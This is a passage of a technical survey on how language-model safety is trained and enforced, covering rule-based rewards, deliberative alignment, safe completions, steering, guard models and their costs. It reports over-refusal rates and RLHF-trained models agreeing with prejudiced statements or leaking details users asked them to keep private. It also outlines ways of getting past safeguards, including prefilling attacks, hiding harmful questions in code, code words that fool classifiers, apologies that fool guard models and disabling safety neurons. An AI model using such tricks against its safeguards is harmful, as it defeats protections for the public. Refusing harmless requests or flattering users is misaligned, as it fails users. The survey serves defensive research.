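Using a separate cost for each harm would require enough labelled examples of each to train a reliable model, and it would add multipliers that have to be kept stable. It also would not fix the hiring example, because a cost for discrimination would still score each recommendation, taken alone, as safe. The cost would have to apply to groups of answers.

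### Training from written rules

Changing a policy on harm usually means collecting new labels, because the old ones reflect the old policy. Methods based on written rules reduce this work by having a model apply the policy.

#### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (2022) describes an early version of training with written rules, from Anthropic. The developers wrote a short list of principles and trained an assistant without human labels for harm. The model first criticised and revised its own answers in light of the principles, and was then trained on the revisions. Next, a model compared pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices provided the preference data for reinforcement learning. One aim was to get rid of evasive answers by encouraging the model to explain its objections.

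Principles such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leave the definition of harm to the model. This helps when nobody can list every case in advance, but it gives developers little control over details.

#### Rule-based rewards

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe a more detailed approach from OpenAI. They had seen annotators prefer answers on self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. Relabelling data to fix such problems is slow, so they broke the policy into simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology", "criticises the user" or "complies with at least part of the request". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward is

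R_total = R_helpful + Σ wᵢφᵢ

where R_helpful comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, φᵢ is mostly the estimated probability of a statement, and wᵢ is its weight. The developers fit the weights to examples ranked by the rules.

Suppose a response that leaks an address has a helpfulness score of 3 and any refusal has a score of 0. The rule weights are −5 for complying, +1 for refusing and −2 for criticising the user. The leak then scores −2, a polite refusal 1 and a scolding refusal −1, so the rules can control both whether the model refuses and its tone. But if the grading model puts the probability that the leak complies at only 0.3, the penalty shrinks to −1.5 and the leak scores 1.5, more than the polite refusal.

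The grader therefore has to judge the individual statements accurately. In tests by Mu and colleagues, accuracy rose from 44% for the smallest grader to 94% for the largest. A model trained with the rules scored 97.1 on a measure combining safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human safety labels. A model trained for helpfulness alone scored 95.8, so much of the advantage over human labels came from avoiding needless refusals.

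#### Deliberative alignment

In both of these methods, the trained model sees only examples or scores, and has to infer the policy from them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach reasoning models the text of the policy itself. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. The training has five steps:

1. Developers add the relevant safety policy to a request, with an instruction to consult it.
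2. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, followed by an answer.
3. A second model, which also has the policy, discards examples with unsafe answers.
4. Developers remove the policy from the request and fine-tune the model on the remaining reasoning and answers.
5. Reinforcement learning then strengthens the behaviour.

The final examples leave out the policy, so the model has to learn to recall it. *STAR-1* (2025) is an open dataset of about 1,000 examples made in a similar way, with written policies for eight harm categories and reasoning from DeepSeek-R1.

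This method can express conditions and exceptions that a single label can't, but it still depends on the policy. OpenAI trained o3 this way, and the model had to choose between complying and refusing, largely according to the user's apparent intent. When asked for the electrical specifications needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance, o3 answered in full if the request looked like an engineering exercise, but refused to give the same information if the wording was slightly more suspicious.

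#### From hard refusals to safe completions

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, use the pyrotechnic example to explain why OpenAI changed its method for GPT-5. The new training judges what the answer contains instead of what the user seems to want. Fine-tuning teaches three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, the reward is

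r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. The scores below are invented to show how the formula works in the pyrotechnic case.

| Answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full specifications | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
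| Safety standards and where to find official data | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| The same, with one detail that slightly breaks the policy | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

Helpfulness cannot make up for a severe violation, and a bare refusal scores low. But the last row shows that a mild violation can still raise the score if it makes the answer more helpful.

OpenAI also changed its policy, which had required models to refuse anything close to instructions for wrongdoing. Models should now judge whether an answer would make harm materially easier, so they can describe common methods of car theft in broad terms. They should still refuse a user who states a harmful intention.

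To isolate the effect of the training, Yuan and colleagues compared two otherwise similar models, one given safe-completion training and the other refusal training. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. The gain in helpfulness, as scored by an automatic grader, was largest on malicious requests. Part of that gain comes from the grader's scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest mark, but the human reviewers' preference does not depend on that scale.

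The remaining mistakes were also less serious. On requests related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models, however, differ in much more than safety training. In the controlled comparison, safety on malicious requests about illicit behaviour fell slightly.

The test prompts also covered hate speech and private information, so the method can be used for refusal, fairness and privacy. But it scores one answer at a time, so it would miss the bias in the hiring example.

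#### What developers report about current models

Refusal training is still in use. OpenAI reports that it trained GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, to refuse harmful requests about cyberattacks more reliably and to respect safety restrictions. It also says new "robustness safety training techniques" made the model harder to manipulate than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over long tasks. These statements describe the training's goals more than its methods. In a September 2026 update to the model's system card, OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings.

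Accounts of other developers' methods cover older models. According to Yuan and colleagues, Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes preferring answers that follow policy and are more helpful, which is close to the aim of safe completions. DeepSeek's report on R1 describes training the model in reasoning, then using a second stage of reinforcement learning to make it more helpful and harmless.

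### Evidence on the choice of method

#### A comparison of 32 models

In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 open-weight models from 13 families with five sets of harmful requests and many kinds of attack. Judging the models by the most successful attack on each set, they found OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B the safest, followed by Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B. The models DeepSeek distilled from R1 and the Mistral v0.3 and Seed-OSS families were the most vulnerable.

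Model size did not predict safety, and in most families with several sizes, the larger models were easier to attack. Later training mattered more than size. Distillation, here fine-tuning a model on another model's reasoning, often weakened safety. After DeepSeek distilled R1's reasoning into Llama 3.1 70B, the success rate of one attack against the Llama model rose from 7.9% to 58.6%.

Reasoning had mixed effects. Li and colleagues tested four models that can answer either directly or after a chain of thought. Without an added attack on the reasoning, harmful content appeared in 9.3% of direct responses and 16.3% of responses with reasoning. Most of this gap came from the reasoning text, since only 10.8% of the final answers were harmful. Reasoning helped, however, when an attacker supplied the start of the response. On one test set, GPT-OSS-120B resisted this attack completely when it reasoned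 first, but failed 35.2% of the time when it did not.

The ranking does not show which training method is best, because the developers used different data, policies and amounts of effort. Comparisons between versions of the same model are more informative. They suggest that training a model for another purpose can undo its safety training, so developers need to repeat their safety tests after every training stage.

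#### Three methods on the same models

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models with each of three methods: ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning on answers that begin with reasoning about safety, and ORPO. Like DPO, ORPO learns from pairs of answers, but without a frozen reference model. Each cell below gives the success rate of jailbreak prompts, then the over-refusal rate on XSTest.

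| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47.8% / 59.6% | 44.2% / 36.0% | 35.3% / 62.4% |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 45.3% / 42.8% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 36.6% / 24.0% |
| ORPO | 21.8% / 34.4% | 3.4% / 31.6% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

ORPO and reasoning both led to fewer refusals of harmless requests than ordinary fine-tuning in all three models. ORPO gave the best protection against jailbreaks, while reasoning produced the fewest needless refusals in two of the models. The choice between them depends on whether it matters more to prevent jailbreaks or to avoid needless refusals.

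The training data were only partly matched, although the researchers describe them as matched. The fine-tuned models learned from 20,000 examples, of which 16,000 were harmless, while ORPO used 11,179 prompts with paired answers from BeaverTails. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from the data.

Nguyen and colleagues also examined how each method changed the models internally. In all three models, ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO produced refusal directions more similar to each other than to the one produced by training with reasoning. In Llama, a single attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, had the largest effect on refusal after ordinary fine-tuning, while ORPO spread the effect more widely. In Gemma, both methods spread it evenly, so the distribution also depends on the starting model.

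They conclude that no method achieved all three desirable properties: refusal that does not depend on a few components, safety that can change without loss of ability, and behaviour that small edits can correct. They call this a trilemma, which implies that the properties conflict, but testing three methods on models of one size can't establish that. Their measurements also vary somewhat, since the same model refused 18 of 256 harmless prompts in one run and complied with them in another.

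#### The safety tax

Safety training can reduce a model's other abilities. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in reasoning models with 32 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 harmful requests, using either "direct refusal" or SafeChain examples. Direct refusal examples contained a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal, while SafeChain examples contained long reasoning about each request. The table shows results for the model s1.1.

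| Stage | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then direct refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training in reasoning made the model much less safe. Training it on direct refusals restored safety but left it worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. SafeChain reduced its reasoning ability less but also improved safety less. In another model, LIMO, SafeChain reduced accuracy on science questions from 49.5% to 41.4% without making answers any safer.

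Huang and colleagues write that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. However, their experiment is a severe test, because the safety data contained no maths or science problems to maintain the model's skills, and its direct refusals taught the model to stop thinking after a few words.

Their own results suggest that the loss may be smaller when the safety data resembles the model's own writing. SafeChain's examples came from a DeepSeek model, and DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight model lost only one percentage point on the science questions after training on them, although its safety also improved only modestly. That effect would also explain why the imitation method that Shang and colleagues tested, in which the model wrote its own responses, improved safety without reducing average ability.

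Including ordinary examples in safety training can also help protect a model's general abilities. ABS-Align, a training method from 2026, uses equal numbers of safety and general examples. After this training, Llama 3 8B's score on a common-sense test rose from 64.9% to 67.3%, while Gemma 2 2B's fell from 60.3% to 58.0%. Both changes are small, but common-sense tests do not show whether the same mixture would protect long mathematical reasoning.

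### Safety in the first words of an answer

Several of these methods share a weakness. Kumar and colleagues cite a finding by Qi and others that safety training is "shallow", meaning it acts mostly on the first few tokens of an answer.

The loss used in supervised fine-tuning may explain this. Suppose a model gives "I" a probability of 0.05 at the start of a refusal. After "I can't help with", even a model with little safety training may give each remaining word a probability of 0.9. The first word then contributes as much to the loss as about 28 later ones. Training can therefore remove most of the loss by changing how answers begin, without teaching the model to stop a harmful answer it has already started.

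Prefilling attacks exploit this by supplying the opening words of the model's answer. In the 32-model comparison, the strongest version made attacks 3.4 times as successful on average when models answered without reasoning first. Li and colleagues explain that safety data usually teaches a model to judge the user's words, but not harmful words already in its own answer.

One remedy is to train the model on answers that start badly and then recover. Training with the safety reflections described earlier is similar, since the model learns to label its own text as it writes. Reasoning can also help because it gives the model a chance to reconsider.

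Kumar and colleagues changed the order of the training data instead. They scored each preference pair by how closely the untrained model's own answer resembled the safe one, then ran DPO in three stages from easy pairs to hard ones, using the model from each stage as the reference for the next. Compared with ordinary DPO, this reduced harmful responses on unfamiliar test sets by 13.6 percentage points and the success rate of five attacks by 16.5 points. The preference for safe answers also extended further into the text. They started with models whose safeguards had been removed, so the gains may be smaller for models that already have safety training.

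#### Spreading safety through the network

Safety can also be concentrated in a few parts of the network, which is a different problem from its concentration in a few words. If refusal depends on a small set of neurons, anyone who has the weights can find those neurons and disable them. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) present ABS-Align as a remedy:

1. They compare a model's activations on closely matched harmful and harmless prompts, and find the neurons that differ most.
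2. They freeze these neurons and temporarily switch off the most important ones.
3. They train the rest of the model with DPO to restore safe behaviour.
4. They switch off more of the original safety neurons at regular intervals and continue training, until all of them are off.
5. They switch the original neurons back on.

The model ends up with its old safety neurons and new ones elsewhere. Removing all the neurons at once would damage other abilities and make safety harder to relearn.

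For Llama 3 8B, an attack that disables safety neurons scored 0.81 before this training and 0.11 afterwards, on a scale where 1 means fully useful harmful answers. The score for an attack that removes the refusal direction fell from 0.75 to 0.05. The average success rate of ten kinds of reworded prompt fell from 48.3% to 17.8%, although the training data contained no such prompts. Llama 3.2 3B improved less, and the success rate of the reworded prompts fell from 53.1% to 33.0%.

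ABS-Align reduced over-refusal from 5% to 1% for Llama 3 8B. Deep Refusal, a competing defence, resisted most of the same attacks fairly well but refused 48% of the harmless test prompts. That comparison favours ABS-Align, because Dashtbani and Dmitrienko trained their models on 150 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts and tested them on the other 100. A different set of borderline requests would be a fairer test.

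They also exclude attackers who fine-tune the model. Someone who can download the weights and disable neurons can usually fine-tune them too, so spreading safety through the network blocks some ways of removing it but not fine-tuning.

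## Methods applied while the model is running

An operator can also control a model's behaviour while it runs, by adding text to the request, altering the calculation that produces the answer, or blocking the answer. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts such methods by whether they act before, during or after decoding. A company that rents another developer's model can usually add instructions and filters, but it can't change the model's activations without access to its internals.

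### Coverage of refusal, fairness and privacy

The table follows a request through the system. It is based on *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, the survey from May 2026.

| Where the method acts | Harmful requests and answers | Fairness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and retrieved context | Safety instructions, examples of refusals, trusted documents | Fairness instructions, balanced sources | Masking personal details before the model receives them |
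| Checks on the request | Detectors for jailbreaks and planted instructions | Little beyond general toxicity detectors | Detectors for attempts to extract private data |
| Next-word probabilities | Many methods | Mostly studies of how sampling settings affect bias | Filtering retrieved data, adding noise |
| Activations | Many methods for raising or lowering refusal | Steering away from bias, erasing information about groups | Suppressing memorised text |
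| Checks on the answer | Guard models, the most developed use | Detectors of toxicity and hate speech, mostly older | Usually one category in a general guard model |
| Review by a second model | Models that check or challenge an answer | Models that debate or rewrite an answer | Models that find and remove private details |

Every row lists several methods against harmful requests, but the rows for guards and next-word probabilities list few for fairness. The survey suggests that researchers may have neglected fairness guards because they assume post-training already reduces bias. It also lists uses of unlearning at run time in safety and privacy, but none in fairness.

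### Adding safety context

The simplest inference-time method is a line in the system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests. The same line accompanies every request. Research cited in the survey found that general safety prompts can increase refusals even when a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Context Injection*, instead add a report about the particular request:

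1. A separate "defender" model assesses the request before the main model receives it.
2. If the defender judges the request clearly unsafe, the system refuses and never calls the main model.
3. Otherwise, the system puts a short report in front of the request, with a safety level and any risk categories.
4. The main model answers with the report in view.

In the version that uses less compute, a small guard model makes one assessment, and the reports average about 28 tokens. In the version that uses more, an AI agent looks for suspicious patterns, runs classifiers and then writes a longer report, averaging about 186 tokens with GPT-OSS-20B as the agent and 303 with DeepSeek-V3.2.

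The table shows results for Qwen3-Thinking on one set of harmful requests. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the average harm score of the answers on a scale from 1 (safe) to 5.

| Attack | No defence | Short report | Agent, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Agent, GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scholarly-looking citations | 82% / 1.00 | 20% / 1.01 | 7% / 1.00 | 25% / 1.00 |
| Disguised request that the model reassembles | 98% / 3.18 | 67% / 2.33 | 1% / 1.00 | 15% / 1.07 |
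| Story in one message | 75% / 2.04 | 46% / 1.23 | 7% / 1.04 | 26% / 1.05 |
| Story over several messages | 100% / 2.26 | 69% / 1.34 | 54% / 1.39 | 50% / 1.04 |
| Attack on the model's safety reasoning | 88% / 2.77 | 70% / 1.30 | 54% / 1.05 | 27% / 1.04 |

The success rates are misleading because Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no refusal or safety phrase. In the first row, 82% of attacks succeeded by this measure without any defence, yet the average harm score was already 1.00, the lowest possible, so there was almost no harm for the defence to prevent. The second row is much better evidence, since both measures fell sharply with either agent.

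A mistaken report can also make the main model less cautious. In one example, the attacker framed a request about identity theft as an educational project. The small guard labelled it safe, and the main model praised the user's "ethically sound educational framework". The agent with DeepSeek-V3.2 labelled the same request suspicious, and the main model responded cautiously.

Xu and colleagues tested no harmless requests, so their results don't show how many ordinary users the model would refuse because of the reports. They also did not separate the effect of blocking requests from the effect of adding reports.

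### Changing next-word probabilities

A system can combine the main model's next-word probabilities with those of a "safety expert", a model with extra safety training. Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, use the formula

P(word) = P_main(word) + α × [P_expert(word) − P_main(word)]

where α sets the expert's influence. Suppose a harmful request leads the main model to begin with "Sure" with a probability of 0.70, while the expert gives that word 0.05. With α = 0.9, the combined probability is 0.70 − 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.115. With α = 0.1, it is 0.635.

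Applying a high α to every word would make the main model write much like the expert, which is usually smaller and less capable. Shen and colleagues therefore have the main model rate the request's risk first, and set α to 0.9 for risky requests and 0.1 for others. The system then adds up the two models' disagreement as the answer proceeds, giving older disagreement less weight. It uses the formula only when the total passes a threshold, so one unusual word does not normally trigger it.

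#### Rolling back an answer

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) show in *CARE* that constant intervention can badly damage answers. They tested contrastive decoding, which subtracts the word scores of an "uncensored" model from those of the main model. At full strength, this reduced harmful answers from 12.28% to 6.55%, but the quality of answers that had needed no correction fell almost to zero. Both models give high scores to the ordinary words that make a sentence fluent, so the subtraction removes much of the main model's ability to write.

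*CARE* intervenes only when a guard model detects a problem:

1. The system holds back the most recent 40 tokens, so the user sees the answer with a short delay.
2. The guard model checks the whole answer so far after every 20 new tokens.
3. If it finds unsafe content, the system deletes the 40 hidden tokens and returns the model to its earlier state.
4. The model writes a brief criticism of its own answer, beginning "oh I'm sorry, I just realized", and continues from there.
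5. The guard checks the new text, and the system can repeat the process up to five times.

The quality column in the next table gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the answer to one of its own.

| Method | Harmful answers | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding on every word | 6.55% | About 0% |
| Rollback, then contrastive decoding | 4.57% | 49.6% |
| Rollback, then an ordinary second attempt | 10.06% | 58.3% |
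| Rollback, then self-criticism | 4.53% | 56.0% |

Rollback preserved quality because it left most harmless text unchanged. A second attempt by itself did little to improve safety, probably because the model often repeated the same mistake. Self-criticism more than halved the remaining harmful answers but slightly reduced quality.

Users waited an average of 57 tokens, including the initial 40. Holding back more text reduced harmful answers to about 1%, but it increased the wait to about 120 tokens and gradually lowered quality. Allowing more attempts with a small buffer helped much less, and harmful answers levelled off at around 4.5%. These results come from one model with seven billion weights and one dataset, BeaverTails.

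### Steering activations

Activation steering adds a vector, such as the refusal direction described earlier, to the model's activations while it processes a request. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, build the vector from average activations at one layer:

v = average for safe prompts − average for malicious prompts

For each new request, the system then changes the activations h at that layer to

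h′ = h + αv

where α is the strength of the steering. With only two activations, if h = (1, 2), v = (2, 1) and α = 0.5, then h′ = (2, 2.5).

Steering has little effect if its strength, α, is too small, and damages the output if α is too large. In a simplified model, Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that as α increases, the probability of most words associated with the target rises, peaks and then falls. The probability of a few words keeps rising until they account for almost all of the total, so very strong steering would make a model repeat itself. The α at which the peak occurs also depends on the request, so no single α is best for all requests.

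Experiments on complete models show a similar pattern. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), refusals of unsafe requests by two small Qwen3 models peaked at an α of about 0.3 to 0.5. They fell to nearly zero at higher values, more because the models could no longer produce a sensible answer than because they had become willing to help. Refusals of safe requests also rose with α, to about 52% on XSTest for the larger model.

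*Steer2Edit* (2026) reports that raising α from 0 to 1.5 in Llama 2 7B Chat increased the model's safety score from 49.9% to 80.1%, but also raised its over-refusal rate (refusals of harmless requests that look suspicious) from 60.1% to 76.0%. Safety was still improving at 1.5, far above the Qwen3 peak, but values of α are not comparable between studies because the length of v varies. Using the steering vector to edit individual components of the model worked better than steering, with 88.1% safety and 66.4% over-refusal.

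The refusal directions that Joad and colleagues compared had much the same effect at full strength but differed at moderate strength. Those for safety and content policy took effect sooner than those for missing information or tasks beyond the model's abilities.

Steering can also damage unrelated abilities. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method of steering Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty reduced its score on a test of general knowledge by 16 points, because the method also applied corrections to neutral text that needed none. The same method largely preserved the model's abilities when used to steer it towards compassion.

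#### Steering by harm category

An operator may want to restrict only some kinds of content. Ghosh, Ziser and colleagues (2025), in *SAFESTEER*, give the example of a crime-game character who has to talk about crime but should still avoid other harms. They built a separate vector for each harm category.

For questions about physical harm, the best settings reduced unsafe answers by Llama 3 8B from 80% to zero. The answers also became less coherent, and the size of the drop depended on the harmless text used to build the vector. The coherence score fell from 2.93 to 1.95 with harmless versions of the same questions, and from 2.98 to 2.52 with general instructions.

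#### Steering to reduce refusal

Steering can also make a model less cautious, which is useful when retrieved documents cause needless refusals. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B refused 53.4% of harmless requests in a test where the retrieved text could contain harmful material. Steering reduced that rate to 4.3%.

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) reports that steering to reduce over-refusal largely preserved safety on plainly harmful requests but consistently weakened resistance to jailbreak prompts. A test using only ordinary harmful requests would have missed this loss, so developers should also test jailbreaks before accepting that steering has preserved safety.

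### Guard models

Guard models can check requests, answers or both. Some are small classifiers. Others are full language models, which catch nuances that smaller classifiers miss but need more compute to run.

#### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic trains its constitutional classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written set of rules called a constitution. The original version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for requests and another for answers. It increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai.

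Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could scatter pieces of a harmful question through a block of computer code and ask the model to reassemble it. They could also tell the model to use code words, for example calling chemical ingredients "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that could not see the request. The new version therefore checks each answer together with the request:

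1. A linear probe, a very small classifier, calculates a harm score from the model's own activations as it writes. The system averages the score over recent tokens so that one odd word does not raise an alarm.
2. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a larger classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5.
3. The system combines the two scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the larger classifier, and blocks the exchange if the result is too high.

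The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already calculated the activations. In a trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the system sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier and flagged 0.05% for refusal. The added computation was 3.5% of what the previous generation of classifiers required.

Testers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours looking for a single attack that would defeat the system on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness, defined as an attack that drew reasonably detailed answers to more than five of the questions, but no attack that worked on all eight.

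Cunningham and colleagues call this the strongest protection of the four systems they compared. The two-stage system they tested before it had five weaknesses in 569,000 attempts. This one had a single weakness, which is too few to establish that it is better. Expert testers outside the main programme found attacks that worked on all eight questions against the two-stage system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

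The results are still good evidence that an operator can protect a narrow subject with few drawbacks. They don't show that the same design would work for bias or personal information. Questions about weapons are a small part of ordinary traffic, but people constantly mention names, addresses and ethnic groups for good reasons.

#### Refusal wording as a sign of safety

Guard models can learn shortcuts from their training data, much as language models learn to refuse requests that contain certain words. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined WildGuardMix, a common training set for guards, and found that all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts were labelled "unharmful". A guard trained on this data could learn to treat an apology as a sign that an answer is safe.

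The researchers tested nine guards by adding a sentence such as "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request" to harmful answers, leaving the harmful content in place. WildGuard-7B at first classified 67.4% of the harmful answers in one test set as harmful. With this sentence at the start, it relabelled 37.7% of the whole set as harmless, more than half of the answers it had classified correctly. Adding neutral sentences, such as one about the capital of France, changed its classification for only 0.7%.

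The problem also affected versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, and was generally worse in smaller models. Two guards trained on data with more varied safe answers, including explanations and offers of other help, were barely more sensitive to refusal wording than to neutral text. Switching off a small set of components in the other seven guards reduced the average failure rate from 16.4% to 3.4%, but one guard still failed on 11.7% of harmful answers.

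An attacker could exploit the shortcut by asking a model to apologise before it complies. The shortcut might also make *CARE* look better than it is, since its self-criticism begins with an apology and a guard then checks the result. Hu and colleagues got similar results with "wait" as the opening, which suggests that the apology alone does not explain the improvement. People should still check a sample of the answers that such a system passes.

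### Base rates and layers of defence

Even an accurate guard can stop more harmless requests than harmful ones if harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful. A guard catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It stops

0.95 × 1,000 = 950 harmful requests
0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990 harmless requests

Only 950 of the 10,940 stopped requests (8.7%) are harmful. Catching every harmful request would raise this share to just 9.1%. For half of the stopped requests to be harmful, the guard could flag at most about 0.095% of harmless ones. Anthropic's system, which flagged 0.05% of all traffic, would stop about 500 requests in a million, but it covers a much narrower set of harms.

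An operator can add a second guard in two ways. The table applies if both guards have the error rates above and their errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One guard | 950 | 9,990 |
| Two guards, either of which can block | About 998 | About 19,880 |
| Two guards, which must both agree | About 903 | About 100 |

Letting either guard block a request catches nearly all harmful requests but doubles the needless refusals. Requiring both guards to agree removes 99% of the needless refusals but misses 47 more harmful requests. As with the earlier choice between Llama and DeepSeek, the better arrangement depends on how serious each type of error is.

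Real guards often make the same mistakes. If the second guard also flagged half of the 9,990 harmless requests, requiring agreement would still stop 4,995 of them. Layers therefore work best when they use different information. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with those of a separate classifier than two classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also gave better protection than combining two classifiers.

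Review by other language models has a similar limit. In some systems, one model proposes an answer, another criticises it and a third decides. *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* warns that agents built on the same model can reinforce each other's errors, that one persuasive agent can sway a group, and that debate can make jailbreaks more successful. Each request may also need several rounds of calls, which makes many of these systems too slow for live chat.

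### Unfairness across answers

A guard that judges one exchange at a time cannot detect the bias in the hiring example, where the model recommended 60 men and 40 women. Each exchange recommends or rejects a man or a woman, and a fair model that recommends 50 of each produces the same kinds of exchange in different numbers.

If the reasons look equally plausible, even a more accurate guard has to give each kind of exchange the same verdict whichever model produced it. The guard could block every rejection of a woman, but the employer would then receive recommendations for all the women and only some of the men.

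An operator could instead keep a log and compare how often the model recommends men and women. The log would need to cover many decisions, since a difference between six of ten men and four of ten women could easily be chance. The operator would also have to record or infer each applicant's sex, so checking for fairness can require collecting more personal data.

The run-time fairness method described earlier compares the model's probabilities for male and female versions of each application. This can reveal unequal treatment of a single applicant, but it at least doubles the computation required.

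Guards can also introduce unfairness. Suppose 10% of the harmless requests in the earlier calculation are in a dialect that the guard handles badly, and it wrongly flags 3% of them. If it wrongly flagged 0.78% of the others, its overall error rate would still be 1%, but speakers of the dialect would be almost four times as likely to have a harmless request blocked. *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* recommends measuring the difference in refusal rates between groups, which an overall error rate does not show.

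### Advantages and costs

Inference-time methods are quick to revise. If a new jailbreak spreads, an operator may be able to update a guard or a system prompt within days, without retraining the main model and repeating all its tests.

The rules can also vary by place and user. For example, a system that knows the user's country can add the local crisis hotline to the model's instructions. A hospital and a game studio can use the same model with different limits.

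A guard can also log each decision. The May 2026 survey recommends recording which component acted, the policy it applied, the risk score and the threshold. An auditor could then tell whether a rise in refusals came from the model or from a filter, which is hard to do when a change is spread across the model's weights. But the logs can contain sensitive requests, so they need protection too.

The drawback is that the operator pays to check every request, including the great majority that are harmless. Anthropic's design shows that a cheap first check can keep this cost low, but if that check is a probe, the operator needs access to the model's activations. A company that rents its model has to pay for a separate guard or accept weaker checks.

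Over-refusal is a more serious objection, because several filters that each seem acceptable can together block many harmless requests. Operators therefore need to test the complete system on ordinary traffic, since testing each part separately would miss this effect.

None of these methods protects a model once its weights are public. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the system prompt, the guard or the steering vector. They can also use steering to make the model less safe. The survey cites a study in which researchers steered a few attention heads to make models disclose private information.

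## Whether the behaviours improve and deteriorate together

An operator can use a guard model to screen for one kind of harm, but training a language model changes the weights it uses for every answer. If refusal, fairness and privacy depended on the same features of the model, training that improved one would usually improve the others, and damage to one would usually affect the others too. That would be a stronger reason to group them under one heading than the fact that developers list them together.

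### Training on general preferences

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) ran an early test of this assumption. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for the preference training described earlier. They trained three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion weights, and the 7-billion-weight version of the first Llama model, on about 100,000 examples from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Each model went through supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, then either reinforcement learning or DPO.

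The table shows average changes over the four models and both methods, relative to the models' starting values.

| Behaviour | What the test counted | Change | Where most of it arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral judgement | Failures to recognise 983 wrong acts as wrong | Down 31% | Both stages |
| Stereotypes | Agreement with 1,152 prejudiced statements | Up 150% | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Privacy | Disclosure of details that the user had asked the model to keep private | Up 12% | Preference training |
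| Truthfulness | Correct answers to 817 questions about common misconceptions | Down 25% | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Toxicity | The most toxic of five continuations of provocative text | Almost none | A small rise, then a fall |

Li and colleagues suggest that the models learned to agree with users. People who rate answers for helpfulness tend to prefer an assistant that goes along with them. A model trained on those ratings may also go along with a prejudiced statement, or with a request to repeat a phone number it has just promised to keep private.

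The design of the tests fits this account but makes the moral improvement less impressive. The correct answer in the moral test was always "yes, this is against human morality", because every act was wrong, while the stereotype test used only prejudiced statements, so "yes, I agree" was always wrong. A model that said "yes" to everything would get a perfect score on the first test and the worst possible score on the second. Part of the apparent gain in ethics could therefore come from the same habit of saying "yes" that produced the stereotypes. Adding harmless acts to the moral test would have distinguished moral judgement from that habit.

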